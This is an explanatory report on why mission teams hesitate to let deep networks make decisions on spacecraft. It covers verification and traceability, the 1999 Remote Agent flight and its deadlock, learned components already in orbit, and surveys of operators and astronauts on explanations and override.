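# Trust in deep networks that make decisions on spacecraft

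## How flight software is accepted and what a deep network changes

A deep network is a function with many layers of adjustable weights. Training fits these weights to data, so a programmer doesn't have to write the rules by hand. Neural networks have worked in orbit since 2004, mostly on scientific measurements and images of the Earth, but mission teams have been slow to let them make decisions that could lead to the loss of the spacecraft. One reason engineers give is that nobody can reliably say why a network produced a given output. How much of the caution this explains depends on what any flight software must satisfy before launch, and on what else makes people careful with a machine they will never touch again.

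### The acceptance process

Mission acceptance is the decision by those responsible for a mission to fly a component and let it act. For software, this decision rests on verification, which checks that the software meets its requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements fit the mission. Engineers start from a statement such as "the spacecraft shall keep its antenna within half a degree of the Earth". They break this into requirements on the software, then into lower-level requirements that fix how the code will do the job, and they record which code implements each requirement. A reviewer can then trace a requirement to its code and tests, or trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. A line that serves no requirement indicates either a gap in the requirements or code that should not be there.

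NASA sorts its software into classes and demands more of the critical ones. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes how Copilot, a tool that generates small monitoring programs, follows the rules for Class D, which covers research and technology software. Software that flies a spacecraft falls into stricter classes, but even in Class D, each code change must trace to a documented issue and a milestone, and a developer who fixes a bug must supply a script that reproduces the bug and then shows that it is gone.

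Qualification is the formal name for proving that a design is fit to fly. *The Final Frontier* (Kothari, Liberis and Lane, 2020) lists its four parts as analysis, testing, inspection and demonstration. Inspection means reading the code and documents, testing means running the software on chosen inputs, and demonstration means showing it at work. Analysis uses reasoning to cover the cases that no test will reach, and it works very well for classical controllers.

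Take a spacecraft that turns about one axis and has moment of inertia $J$. A proportional-derivative controller, the standard kind, commands the torque

$$u = -k_p\,\theta - k_d\,\omega$$

where $\theta$ is the pointing error, $\omega$ is the rate of turn, and $k_p$ and $k_d$ are two gains that an engineer picks. Torque equals inertia times angular acceleration, so the error obeys $J\ddot\theta + k_d\dot\theta + k_p\theta = 0$. For any positive gains the error dies away from every starting point. If $k_d/(2\sqrt{k_p J})$ is below 1 the spacecraft swings back and forth as it settles, and otherwise it does not. A few lines of algebra have covered infinitely many cases.

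Real spacecraft have solar panels that flex and fuel that sloshes in the tanks. Engineers treat these motions as disturbances and design linear controllers robust enough to withstand them, as Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*. This approach reduces performance, and a large spacecraft may need tens of minutes or even hours for one big turn, but it lets an engineer check on paper that the controller is correct.

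Ground tests then run the code on the flight processor, connected to real sensors and actuators. According to *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), traditional tests mostly show that the code executes correctly on the hardware, and often use pre-recorded data. This approach is reasonable when analysis has already established how the function behaves, but it doesn't test what happens when a decision moves the vehicle and so changes the next input.

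Engineers supplement the software for normal operations with fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), the functions that detect a fault, locate it and put the spacecraft in a safe condition. The spacecraft then usually waits for people on the ground. Fully autonomous operation would have to work without them, so NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) lists detecting and compensating for faults without human help among its requirements.

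Finally, engineers consider flight heritage, which is a component's record of working on earlier missions. No laboratory can produce this evidence, and engineers reserve the top level of their usual nine-level technology readiness scale for technology that has succeeded in flight. A new method starts without flight heritage, however good it is.

### Engineering reasons for caution

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues write in *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a workshop series, that "Engineers cannot go to Mars to fix rovers". In Earth orbit, servicing spacecraft have docked with communications satellites and extended their lives, but rescues are still risky. In August 2026 NASA gave up its plan to save the $500 million Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory from re-entering the atmosphere, as Aerospace America reported in *NASA calls off Swift observatory boost attempt, citing ‘control issue’* (2026).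 Swift's cost is not unusually high. Chapin and colleagues put an ordinary geostationary communications satellite at hundreds of millions of dollars and the James Webb Space Telescope at more than ten billion.

A signal takes hours to travel to the outer solar system and back. *Emerging Autonomy Solutions for Human and Robotic Deep Space Exploration* (Luebbers, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes how missions there have relied on rigid command sequences that people plan weeks or months ahead. The signal delay is a reason to give spacecraft more autonomy, since a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would last perhaps twenty days and could not spend them waiting for instructions. But such autonomy calls for caution, because a bad decision can do its damage within minutes, before anyone on Earth can step in.

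Flight computers are slow because they need parts hardened against radiation, which flips bits and destroys transistors. Kothari and colleagues estimate that hardened parts run at half the speed of ordinary ones and cost many times as much. The main computer of the Perseverance rover, launched in 2020, has a 200 MHz RAD750 processor and 256 MB of memory. Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Orbit*, cite this computer to explain why spacecraft have stayed with classical algorithms. The robotic servicing spacecraft of the US defence research agency DARPA carries five boards at 800 MHz. Slow processors rule out large vision networks, but they are a weaker reason to exclude learned controllers, which Hobbs and colleagues describe as small, typically with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 units each. The largest of these needs about 1.3 million multiplications per decision.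 Kothari and colleagues estimate that a 100 MHz space processor takes three seconds to do under 300 million, so the controller would need about a hundredth of a second per decision.

The difficulty with learned controllers comes more from training them in simulation. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which maps what a controller observes to what it does, by trial and reward over thousands or millions of simulated runs. That many runs are practical only with a simple simulator, which leaves out some of the conditions the controller will meet in flight. Hobbs and colleagues name unmodelled dynamics, sensor noise and actuator limits as reasons some policies do well in training but fail on hardware. Roboticists on Earth deal with this gap by letting the robot fail, improving the simulator and training again, but a mission with only one spacecraft cannot let it fail.

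Some of the gap concerns electrical power rather than control. Before Lupu and colleagues flew a vision network on a small satellite, they tested its power supply by running matrix multiplications in an endless loop, which drew more power on average than the network would. When they then trained the network on an engineering model, the computer lost power after about half a minute. The network drew very short spikes of current that the satellite's power system could not supply, and explaining why the network labelled an image as it did would not have revealed this. They fixed the problem by setting the computer to a lower power mode.

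Flights are also scarce, so learned components have had little chance to build a record of successes, or of failures that others could learn from. Hobbs and colleagues describe a resulting "trust gap", in which autonomous systems have not been tested enough to earn trust, and this lack of trust limits further testing. Topcu and colleagues saw the same circle in autonomy generally, where assurance requires deployment at scale, which itself requires assurance.

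### Cultural reasons for caution

Better evidence should resolve engineering objections, but some of the reluctance seems likely to remain. Topcu and colleagues described a "culture of aversion" to autonomy in space applications and scepticism in flight projects. They concluded that functional assurance would not be enough, because autonomy must also give its users a *sense* of assurance. Luebbers and colleagues likewise describe the space community as extremely cautious and prone to prefer deterministic control that it can verify, though they think the consequences of failure justify this.

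Managers have an incentive to fly older controllers. A manager who approves an untried controller and loses a half-billion-dollar satellite must defend that choice to an inquiry, but need not defend flying the older controller and getting less science, since nobody sees the observations that the mission never made. Operators are also accountable for each command they send, and they prepare commands slowly. Chapin and colleagues say that a highly qualified person takes hours to days to generate and verify a single operation of the robotic arm on DARPA's servicing spacecraft.

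This conservatism predates deep networks, since missions were already turning down unfamiliar control methods, or at least not asking for them. Roboticists have long understood nonlinear methods such as computed torque control, which uses a model of a robot's dynamics to calculate the forces needed for a desired motion. These methods come with proofs and contain no learned parts, yet Chapin and colleagues know of no robotic spacecraft mission that has used them. Opacity cannot explain this, though slow processors and the adequacy of linear control for most jobs may be part of the reason.

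### What a network does to the process

A small network that turns an observation $x$ into a command $u$ through two hidden layers computes

$$u = W_3\,\sigma\big(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b_3 .$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ hold the trained numbers. The function $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear change to each intermediate value, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. Without it, the whole expression would reduce to a linear formula like the controller above. That controller has two gains for one axis, while a network at the top of the range that Hobbs and colleagues give has more than 1.3 million weights.

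Traceability is the first thing lost with a deep network. The engineer who chose $k_p$ to stiffen the response and $k_d$ to damp it can explain those choices in a review, but nobody chose the individual weights in $W_2$. Almost every weight also affects almost every output, so no weight or line of code corresponds to the requirement about the antenna. The code that multiplies the matrices is short and fully traceable, but it would be the same whether the controller was good or disastrous.

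Civil aviation has a partial solution. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) applies DO-178C, the established standard for airborne software, and ED-324, a newer standard for machine learning, to a learned component. Engineers describe the network's computation in a formal modelling language, and a qualified code generator turns that description into source code. Because the generator is qualified, they can skip low-level tests of the code it produces. This covers the step from the trained network to the program that runs on board. Engineers must still check the component against its own requirements to establish whether the trained network does what the aircraft needs.

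Inspection is less useful for the same reason, since a reviewer learns nothing from reading a table of a million numbers. Testing is also less informative. Suppose an ordinary program switches off a heater when the battery falls below 20 volts. If it works at 19 volts, it will probably work at 18, because the same branch of code handles both, and a careful tester adds a few cases near 20. A network has no such branches to enumerate. If each hidden unit is either off or on, two layers of 32 units allow up to $2^{64}$ combinations, each with its own linear formula for the output. Most combinations never occur, but nobody has a list of those that do, and a correct output at one input is little evidence that a neighbouring formula is correct. Perception is harder still to test because no independent rule supplies the right answer for a new image, so testers depend on examples that people have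 labelled. Kothari and colleagues call this the lack of a testing oracle. They judged the European verification and software standards, as of 2020, inadequate for automated deep learning systems on spacecraft.

The remaining evidence is largely statistical. If a controller passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. A thousand clean runs support a claim of less than 0.3%, and a claim of less than one in a million needs three million. A fast simulator can run that many, but the bound holds only for the conditions it generates, so the simulation-to-flight gap remains. Mathematical proof would be better. Methods for proving properties of networks exist, but Hobbs and colleagues find them limited to small state spaces and short time horizons, too restrictive for complex spacecraft control. Topcu and colleagues expected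 that engineers might formally verify a control module while checks on neural perception would stay statistical. The matter is still open, and Issa Nesnas of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is to speak on the limits of present verification methods at *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, a short course at the Keck Institute for Space Studies (KISS) in California on 20 October 2026.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that a trained control network is typically static and gives the same action for the same observation. Luebbers and colleagues, however, contrast deterministic control with "non-deterministic" learning, and Kothari and colleagues call deep learning systems less deterministic than other software. This common complaint applies to components that keep learning in flight, but as a general claim it is mistaken, or at least too broad. If a network's weights are frozen, engineers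 can replay the recorded inputs after an incident and reproduce the bad command exactly, which Topcu and colleagues consider a help in tracing the root cause of a failure. The replay does not show which feature of the situation led to the command.

### Explanation, attribution and trust

An explanation is any account a person can use of why a system gave an output. Attribution is a kind of explanation that divides the responsibility for one output among the network's inputs or its internal units. For the proportional-derivative controller, the attribution can be read directly from the equation, since $-k_p\theta$ is the part of the torque due to the pointing error and $-k_d\omega$ is the part due to the rate of turn. In a network, the inputs interact inside every layer, and the division depends on the attribution method.

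Luebbers and colleagues describe another kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which states how an input would have to change for the system to give a different output. For example, the rover would have taken the northern route if the slope had been five degrees gentler.

A person can follow the workings of an interpretable model directly, so it needs no separate method of explanation. Missions such as Rosetta have long used on-board control procedures, which start a fixed series of actions when a given event occurs. An operator can read such a procedure from top to bottom.

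Trust in a system is justified when people's reliance on it matches the evidence that it is reliable in the given conditions. Topcu and colleagues warn that people faced with unreliable or opaque autonomy may refuse to use it or may rely on it too much. A persuasive explanation of a poor system can therefore do harm by increasing people's reliance on it.

Explaining a decision requires more than explaining a prediction. One can check a prediction such as "these pixels are cloud" against the truth, but a decision selects one action over others, and its merit depends on what follows. Explaining why a spacecraft fired a thruster when it did, instead of waiting, requires the goal, the alternatives and the expected consequences, as well as the inputs that mattered.

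Explaining a network's output may not explain the spacecraft's behaviour, as the satellite of Lupu and colleagues shows. Its network marks the pixels of a thermal image that belong to the Moon, a filter estimates the Moon's position from them, and the attitude control system turns the spacecraft towards it. In early runs the satellite kept swinging past its target. On 9 January 2026 the pointing error averaged 580 pixels over the first three minutes, and on 26 January it averaged 7. The network had the same weights on both days. Between the runs the team had doubled the camera's frame rate and reduced a gain that had inadvertently been set to 2, which had made the satellite turn twice as far as it should. Even a perfect attribution for each image would have shown only which pixels led the network to detect the Moon, not why the spacecraft overshot.

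### Networks already in orbit

Kothari and colleagues divide a spacecraft into its payload, the instruments that serve its purpose, and the operations systems that keep it working, pointed and on course. Networks have flown on payloads for more than twenty years. The missions below come from a survey by Lupu and colleagues. The last column follows from the nature of each task.

| Mission | Launch | Task on board | Likely cost of an error |
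|---|---|---|---|
| DEMETER | June 2004 | Analysing wave measurements with a neural network | A missed or mislabelled signal |
| OPS-SAT | December 2019 | Classifying images | A mislabelled image |
| Phi-Sat-1 | September 2020 | Detecting cloud, to send down only useful images | A clear image lost, or a cloudy one sent |
| CogniSAT-6 | March 2024 | Detecting ships and choosing where to look next | A wasted observation |
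| Phi-Sat-2 | August 2024 | Processing Earth observation data in orbit | A faulty data product |

Cloud detection shows why missions wanted to run deep networks on board. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any time. Kothari and colleagues estimate that sending one raw patch of an image takes about 9.5 joules, and that discarding cloud and compressing the rest on board roughly halves that. OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency satellite flown as an orbiting laboratory, went a little further and trained a fault-detection model on board.

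Missions accepted the cloud detector years before the attitude controller, although nobody had explained the detector's outputs to the standard that people ask of a controller. The images it takes as input are arguably harder to account for than the dozen or so numbers that enter an attitude controller. Both networks are opaque in the same way, so opacity alone cannot explain the delay. They differ in how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can undo it. A wrong cloud mask spoils one image and leaves the satellite ready for the next, whereas a wrong thruster command changes the orbit, uses fuel that nobody can replace, and alters every later input to the controller.

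Control tasks also differ in how serious the consequences of failure are. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that early experiments used attitude control because it is simpler to train and safer to test. A satellite that points the wrong way may lose power or contact for a while, but operators can manage that risk more easily than the risk of a collision. Learned attitude controllers have flown. Remote Agent, a program that planned and commanded by symbolic reasoning, had already flown in the 1990s.

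Lupu and colleagues take the least cautious position. They argue that, to a roboticist, space is another environment, and they see "no fundamental reason" to keep learned systems out of it, provided that engineers test them rigorously and can characterise and mitigate their failure modes at reasonable cost. Their own satellite has safeguards that work without anyone knowing why the network produced an output. The flight computer controls power to the experimental payload, which typically runs for less than an hour at a time. A watchdog circuit resets that computer if its software stalls, and each reset boots a copy of the flight software that nobody can alter in flight. If the batteries run low or the electronics overheat, a safe mode switches the payloads off. The antennas work in nearly any attitude, so the satellite can stay in contact with the ground even if the network points it the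 wrong way.

The satellite also has no propulsion and cannot change its orbit, which rules out the worst mistakes. A spacecraft that must dock or land may have no safe response to a bad command, or only a few seconds in which to use one. The argument for trusting a network there depends mostly on the proviso about characterising failure modes, which is hard to satisfy when the network has a million untraceable weights. Attribution is one proposed way to satisfy it, by showing engineers which conditions drive a network towards a bad output before it encounters them in flight.

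## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA gave a program called Remote Agent command of Deep Space 1, so the spacecraft would carry out the program's commands without waiting for approval from Earth. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a news release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), says the spacecraft was nearly 120 million kilometres away and that this was the first time artificial intelligence software had primary command of one.

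Remote Agent reasoned from written descriptions of the spacecraft that engineers could read and check, and it contained no neural network. Its history therefore helps separate the effects of autonomy from the effects of opacity.

### How Remote Agent reasoned

Remote Agent accepted goals instead of the usual timed sequence of commands. In the flight experiment, the goals were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours, according to the developers' account, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000).

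A planner turned the goals and the current state of the spacecraft into a schedule by searching for activities that would complete the plan without breaking any constraint. One constraint required the engine to be in standby immediately before and after thrusting, the spacecraft to hold a steady attitude throughout, and 2,416 watts to be available. If the search reached a dead end, the planner went back and tried another choice. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan of 15 to 25 activities.

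The executive broke each activity into commands, issued them and checked the results. An activity could lock a condition it needed, such as the camera being on. If that condition failed, the executive interrupted the activity and tried to restore the condition. If it could not restore the condition in time, it put the spacecraft into a safe waiting state and requested a new plan from the planner.

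The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. Engineers gave it a model of each component as a set of modes, such as "on", "off", "stuck on" and "unknown", with the readings that each mode should produce. Livingstone then searched for the most probable combination of modes that could explain what the sensors reported:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m P(m) \quad \text{such that } m \text{ is consistent with the model and the observations.}$$

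Here $m$ assigns one mode to every component. Suppose the executive turns a switch off but the switch's position sensor still reads "on". If the current sensor detects no current, the position sensor is most likely broken. If the current sensor does detect current, the switch is probably stuck, because that single fault explains both readings. Otherwise, both sensors would have to be broken.

The developers built ground tools to display this reasoning. One showed the executive's activities on timelines, and another coloured a diagram of the spacecraft according to Livingstone's diagnosis, with red for a permanent failure. A third plotted the progress of the planner's search. A copy of the planner on the ground let the team see what plan to expect, and an engineer could also read the constraints that had led the planner to include an activity. Together, these tools needed only about ten bits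 of telemetry per second on average.

The developers had no way to describe in advance how Remote Agent would behave in new situations. Bernard and colleagues write that this made it hard to specify the limits within which it was guaranteed to act correctly. The developers could explain a plan once they had it, but they could not predict every future plan from that explanation.

### A smaller role before launch

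Remote Agent was originally meant to control the whole mission. In March 1997 the project replaced much of its flight software with software from Mars Pathfinder, and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. The developers prepared a 12-hour test to build confidence and a six-day test to follow it. In March 1999 the project limited thrusting to 12 hours and barred Remote Agent from switching the camera off after each use, because of concerns about temperature. The developers responded with a two-day test.

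In *LISP in Space*, Bell interviewed Ron Garret, who led the executive's development. Garret attributes the 1997 reduction mainly to delays in integrating the components, which came from four teams at three institutions with nobody in charge of the final system. He also says that his bluntness antagonised experienced spacecraft engineers and that colleagues distrusted Lisp, the unusual programming language he favoured. This is one participant's recollection from more than twenty years later, but none of the problems he describes involved being unable to see why the program made a decision.

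Bernard and colleagues report that the planner made the spacecraft team most uncomfortable. Operators were used to fixed sequences and expected to know exactly what the spacecraft would do, but a planner might reach the same goal in different ways. The developers thought this concern was overstated because conventional attitude control and fault protection also respond to the spacecraft's state without consulting operators.

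Remote Agent flew with safeguards that did not depend on its reasoning. A single command from the ground or the spacecraft's fault protection could shut it down. The developers set its fault thresholds slightly lower than those of the conventional system so it could respond first. If it failed to fix a problem quickly enough, the conventional system would terminate it and take over.

### Testing

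The team tested Remote Agent on a series of simulators. The fastest ran at 35 times real time but represented the spacecraft crudely, while the most faithful ran in real time and had other users waiting for them. The team ran ten tests in four weeks on one of the most faithful simulators. They ran 269 planner tests on the fast simulator for each of six software releases, and over 300 broader tests on a better simulator. By April 1999, developers and testers had filed 580 problem reports.

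Automatically generated planner tests still missed important cases. The tests were based on turns of at most 20 minutes, but some turns took over an hour. They also varied parameters in pairs, but one failure depended on three: the time until engine start, the time until the next imaging session and the length of a turn.

During the two-day test, the planner might have to make a new plan at any of 172,800 seconds. The developers read its model and found 25 moments at which the form of the plan would change, then ran 88 cases at, near and between them. They found two more bugs and learned that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of possible start times, so they prepared a contingency procedure for those failures. Readable constraints helped a great deal here because the testers could use them to choose which times to test, which they could not have done with a network's weights.

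As the experiment approached, the team became reluctant to fix bugs because each fix required another round of tests. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to restrict the experiment to avoid triggering a known bug.

### The flight and the deadlock

A fault outside Remote Agent on 6 May took about a week to resolve, and the project also reclaimed a week to prepare for an asteroid encounter. With little time left, the project agreed to skip the 12-hour test. Bernard and colleagues take this as strong evidence of confidence in Remote Agent, though the tight schedule was also a reason to skip the test.

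Remote Agent took control on the morning of 17 May. The planner soon began backtracking far more than it had in a ground test the previous day, although the team believed the conditions were identical. The team saw the difference at once in a plot of the planner's search, and later traced it to a file of asteroid targets that differed between the spacecraft and the simulator. The planner had correctly solved a slightly different problem. The developers had written the planner and could watch it search, yet they admit that their discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics.

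The planner then handled a simulated failure that kept the camera from turning off, and the spacecraft took its navigation images and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on 18 May the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off. The spacecraft was healthy, but the executive had stopped in the middle of the plan.

The cause was a deadlock, in which two concurrent parts of a program each wait for the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code. In simplified form, one of the two threads ran this loop:

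```
repeat:
    if my_count equals event_1_count:
        wait for event_1
    my_count = event_1_count
    signal event_2
```

The counter was there to stop the thread from waiting for an event that had already happened. It failed when events occurred in this order:

1. The first thread compares the counts and finds them equal, so its next step is to wait.
2. Before it starts waiting, the processor switches to the second thread, which signals event 1. The counter goes up, but a signal wakes only threads that are already waiting.
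3. The second thread reaches its own waiting step and stops until someone signals event 2.
4. The first thread resumes where it left off. It doesn't repeat the comparison, so it waits for a signal that has already passed.

Only the first thread can signal event 2, so both threads wait forever. The fix is to put the comparison and the wait in a critical section, which is code that other threads cannot interrupt.

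The dangerous gap is very short, and whether a switch falls inside it depends on everything else the processor is doing. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes the computer scientist Nicola Muscettola, who said the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. If those runs had been independent samples of flight conditions, they would have supported a failure rate below about 0.1% per run. The deadlock appeared within a day of the first run in space, more plausibly because timing on the spacecraft differed from timing on the ground than because the team was very unlucky.

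The team found the fault by late afternoon. Telemetry showed that Remote Agent was still running, had not abandoned the plan and had missed more than one command, which pointed to a blocked executive. The executive could still accept low-level commands, which the team used to gather more information before stopping the experiment. JPL credited Remote Agent with supplying all the clues, which is generous, since people still had to work out what had happened from the telemetry and the code.

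Overnight the developers prepared a six-hour test to complete the remaining 30% of their objectives, along with a patch for the deadlock. The project accepted the test but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough, even though the engineers by then knew exactly why the executive had stopped and how to fix it. The project preferred to fly with the known bug, which ground experience suggested would rarely recur.

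The second run, on 21 May, met the remaining objectives despite another fault. A message about the ion engine was lost between the conventional flight software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The error proved harmless, but the developers never found its cause. Unexplained failures can therefore occur in legible software as well as in robots with learned controllers, such as Astrobee, which much later had a docking failure that also went unexplained.

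### What formal analysis had found

Two years before the flight, Havelund's group at NASA's Ames Research Center had found the same kind of error elsewhere in the executive. They used SPIN, a model checker, which explores every order in which concurrent steps can occur rather than the few that a test samples. They spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model. SPIN searched between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds per model.

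The search found five errors. In one, a background process checked that everything was consistent and then waited to be notified of a change, so it could miss a change that happened between the check and the wait. Havelund and colleagues recommended a critical section to prevent this. After the analysis ended, the developers repeated the mistake in new code, which failed in flight. Nobody had checked the new code in the same way because the 1997 work was a trial of the method, with no mandate or staff to verify all of Remote Agent.

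After the deadlock, the developers gave the group their source code without saying where the bug was. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines and passed them to others, who built a model in Java. By Sunday morning a model checker had reported the deadlock. The exercise was a fair test of speed, but it was not wholly blind because the group knew that the failure involved communication between processes, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

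In Bell's interview, Garret recalls having a formal proof that the executive's language preserved its safety properties. This is hard to reconcile with the account from Havelund's group, who analysed part of the executive and found bugs in it. They had simplified that part by hand, without proving that the simplification preserved errors.

### Was opacity the obstacle?

Engineers could inspect Remote Agent's reasoning, but it still met resistance, so software does not have to be opaque for people to be reluctant to use it. Operators wanted to predict the spacecraft's behaviour, and managers wanted evidence that the software would work. Even a perfect attribution method for deep networks would not meet either demand.

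Opacity still matters. The engineers diagnosed the deadlock in a day because each step of the program had a meaning, and Havelund's group could check the executive because its logic was small enough to model. A network with a million weights has neither advantage. Legibility helped the people who tested and repaired Remote Agent more than it reassured the people who had to accept it, so opacity may cause a mission the most trouble in verification.

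Failures of a network with frozen weights are easier to investigate than Remote Agent's were, because engineers can replay them. Remote Agent's executive could run correctly thousands of times and then deadlock because of a small change in timing. But the network would still run inside ordinary concurrent software, which could deadlock in the same way and stop it.

### Narrower roles

Garret (2012), in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, calls the flight a technological success but "a political disaster", and blames it for NASA's failure to fly another autonomous mission. Yet JPL announced in *Futuristic Software Demonstrated On Deep Space 1 Wins NASA Award* (1999) that Remote Agent had shared the agency's Software of the Year award. Garret is right that handing control of a whole interplanetary spacecraft to software did not become normal practice, but NASA did accept autonomy in smaller jobs.

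The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment ran on Earth Observing-1, a satellite launched in November 2000. It looked for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods in the satellite's images, and its planner could schedule another observation without waiting for commands from the ground. Lupu and colleagues describe it as one of the first uses of statistical machine learning on a spacecraft. The experiment used a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes from labelled examples, and later a method that estimates the mixture of materials in each pixel. Operators set the observing goals, and the satellite's conventional fault protection stayed in place. A false detection would usually waste an observation.

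Missions have accepted weak evidence when mistakes have such minor consequences. The Intelligent Payload Experiment, a small satellite launched in 2013, carried an image classifier trained on four hand-labelled pictures from a high-altitude balloon. According to Lupu and colleagues, the classifier was still highly accurate in orbit.

On Mars, a program called AEGIS selects rocks for the rovers' instruments to examine. Scientists specify the features that interest them, and AEGIS finds rocks in a camera image, ranks them and points an instrument at the best. It can do this after a drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the new surroundings. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, lists autonomous data collection on new targets among the capabilities that have significantly extended what Mars rovers can do. AEGIS does not decide where the rover drives, and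 the science team chooses when to use it. If it picks an uninteresting rock, the rover loses a little time and power, and the scientists can choose another target in the next plan.

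## What spacecraft operators say they need

Operators wanted to know in advance what Remote Agent would do. When researchers later asked spacecraft operators and astronauts what they want from systems that learn from data, many asked for explanations. Experiments on whether explanations help people rely on the right systems at the right times have mostly involved doctors, students and the general public.

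### Satellite operators

*AI-Based Spacecraft Operations and the Issue of Lacking Trust* (Hülsmann and Förstner, 2023) reported the first results of a questionnaire for space operations professionals in Germany and the rest of Europe. Hülsmann and Förstner work at the Universität der Bundeswehr München, a university of the German armed forces. The university has also offered student projects on trust in satellite operations, including one to create a trust rating for AI applications.

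Spacecraft operators name complexity and "black-box behaviour" as obstacles. The second term means that they can see a system's inputs and outputs, but not what happens in between. Operators with no experience of AI say that they therefore neither understand nor trust such systems.

Hülsmann and Förstner propose evaluating a system on three groups of criteria: explainability and interpretability; performance and robustness; and the testing concept and overall verifiability. They want the evaluation to consider what both developers and users need and know. Only the first group concerns understanding the system. The other two would apply equally to software that anyone could read, and an explanation can't satisfy them. For example, an alarm system might give a clear reason for every alarm and still raise too many.

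The questionnaire's purpose was to find out why operators lack trust, so it is better evidence of sceptical operators' objections than of how common scepticism is. Hülsmann and Förstner also write that AI on spacecraft and in their operation had not progressed beyond research. Networks had already flown in payloads, so the claim is too strong there, but it fits operations on the ground. Two years later, Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations*, still described AI in ground operations as immature and not widely adopted.

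### Astronauts and analogue crews

For the doctoral dissertation *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) surveyed astronauts and analogue astronauts, who live in mock spacecraft on Earth while researchers study them. The survey went to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analogue astronaut office in the summer of 2025. Of these 123 people, 27 began the survey and 25 finished it. Seventeen of the 27 were analogue astronauts, and eight had flown in space.

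Respondents could choose more than one preferred role for AI in decisions. Sixteen chose collaboration between people and AI, 14 chose human decisions with AI as a tool, and nobody chose full autonomy.

Anderson then described four situations: running life support and rationing supplies, doing routine checks, repairing a carbon dioxide scrubber while its backup works, and responding to a micrometeorite hole in the hull. For each one, respondents said how much authority AI should have, how reliable it should be, how fully it should explain its decisions and whether a person should be able to override it. Respondents most often chose the role of an "assistant" that carries out commands under supervision, and nearly everyone wanted an override available at all times.

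The share of respondents who demanded a system that is at least 99% error-free rose as the situations became more severe, and reached 92% in one of them. The link to severity is imperfect, because life support came first in the list and errors there are arguably more dangerous than errors in the routine checks that came second. The 99% threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because a system that meets it and makes 100 decisions a day could still make about one mistake a day, which would be alarming in a life-support controller.

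Respondents would accept only minimal risk of AI failure in life support, navigation and emergency response, but some would accept moderate or even severe risk in scientific experiments. Missions followed much the same pattern with cloud detection and attitude control.

In one situation, 84% of participants wanted AI decisions to be fully explainable. Some pointed out that this may not be feasible in real time, and a crew dealing with a hull breach would have little time to read an explanation. Anderson suggests studying brief explanations during an event, followed by detailed logs.

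### What 25 respondents can establish

Anderson calculates a margin of error from the standard formula for a small population:

$$E = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

Here $n = 25$ is the number of respondents, $N = 123$ is the population and $p$ is the share giving some answer. $E$ is largest when $p = 0.5$, at about 17.6 percentage points. But the formula assumes a random sample, and these respondents volunteered, perhaps because they had strong views on AI. Of the respondents, 21 wanted full explanations. The true share would be 17% if all 98 nonrespondents disagreed with them and 97% if all 98 agreed. The real figure is presumably far from both extremes, but we can't determine it from this survey.

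The unanimous rejection of full autonomy is a more reliable finding. If the 27 people who answered that question were a random sample, the $3/n$ rule would put support for full autonomy below about 11%. They were volunteers, but they would have to be very unusual for such support to be common among their colleagues. A sample this small can also reveal concerns that engineers had missed, though it can't reliably show whether the eight people who had flown in space differed from the 17 analogue astronauts.

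Respondents answered separate questions about reliability, explanation and override, so they did not have to say whether they would give up some reliability for a better explanation. A mission may face that choice when deciding between a network and a simpler controller that is easier to understand.

Astronauts are on board when a system fails and may be able to take control at once, whereas a ground operator of a distant probe learns of a bad decision only when the signal arrives.

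### Who needs which kind of understanding

Kotowski and colleagues, who worked on AI assurance for the European Space Agency, distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably.

| Term | Meaning | Who needs it in space operations |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | The system can give understandable reasons for a decision | Operators, to check and trust autonomous actions during a mission |
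| Interpretability | A person can directly understand how the model works | Engineering teams, to assess risks and validate the logic |
| Transparency | Developers are open about how they built and trained the system and how it operates | People who audit a system or check its compliance |

Remote Agent fits this division because its interpretability mostly helped engineers. Anderson, by contrast, treats the wish for full explanations as a wish for transparency, so the survey can't show whether crews also want to know how developers trained a system.

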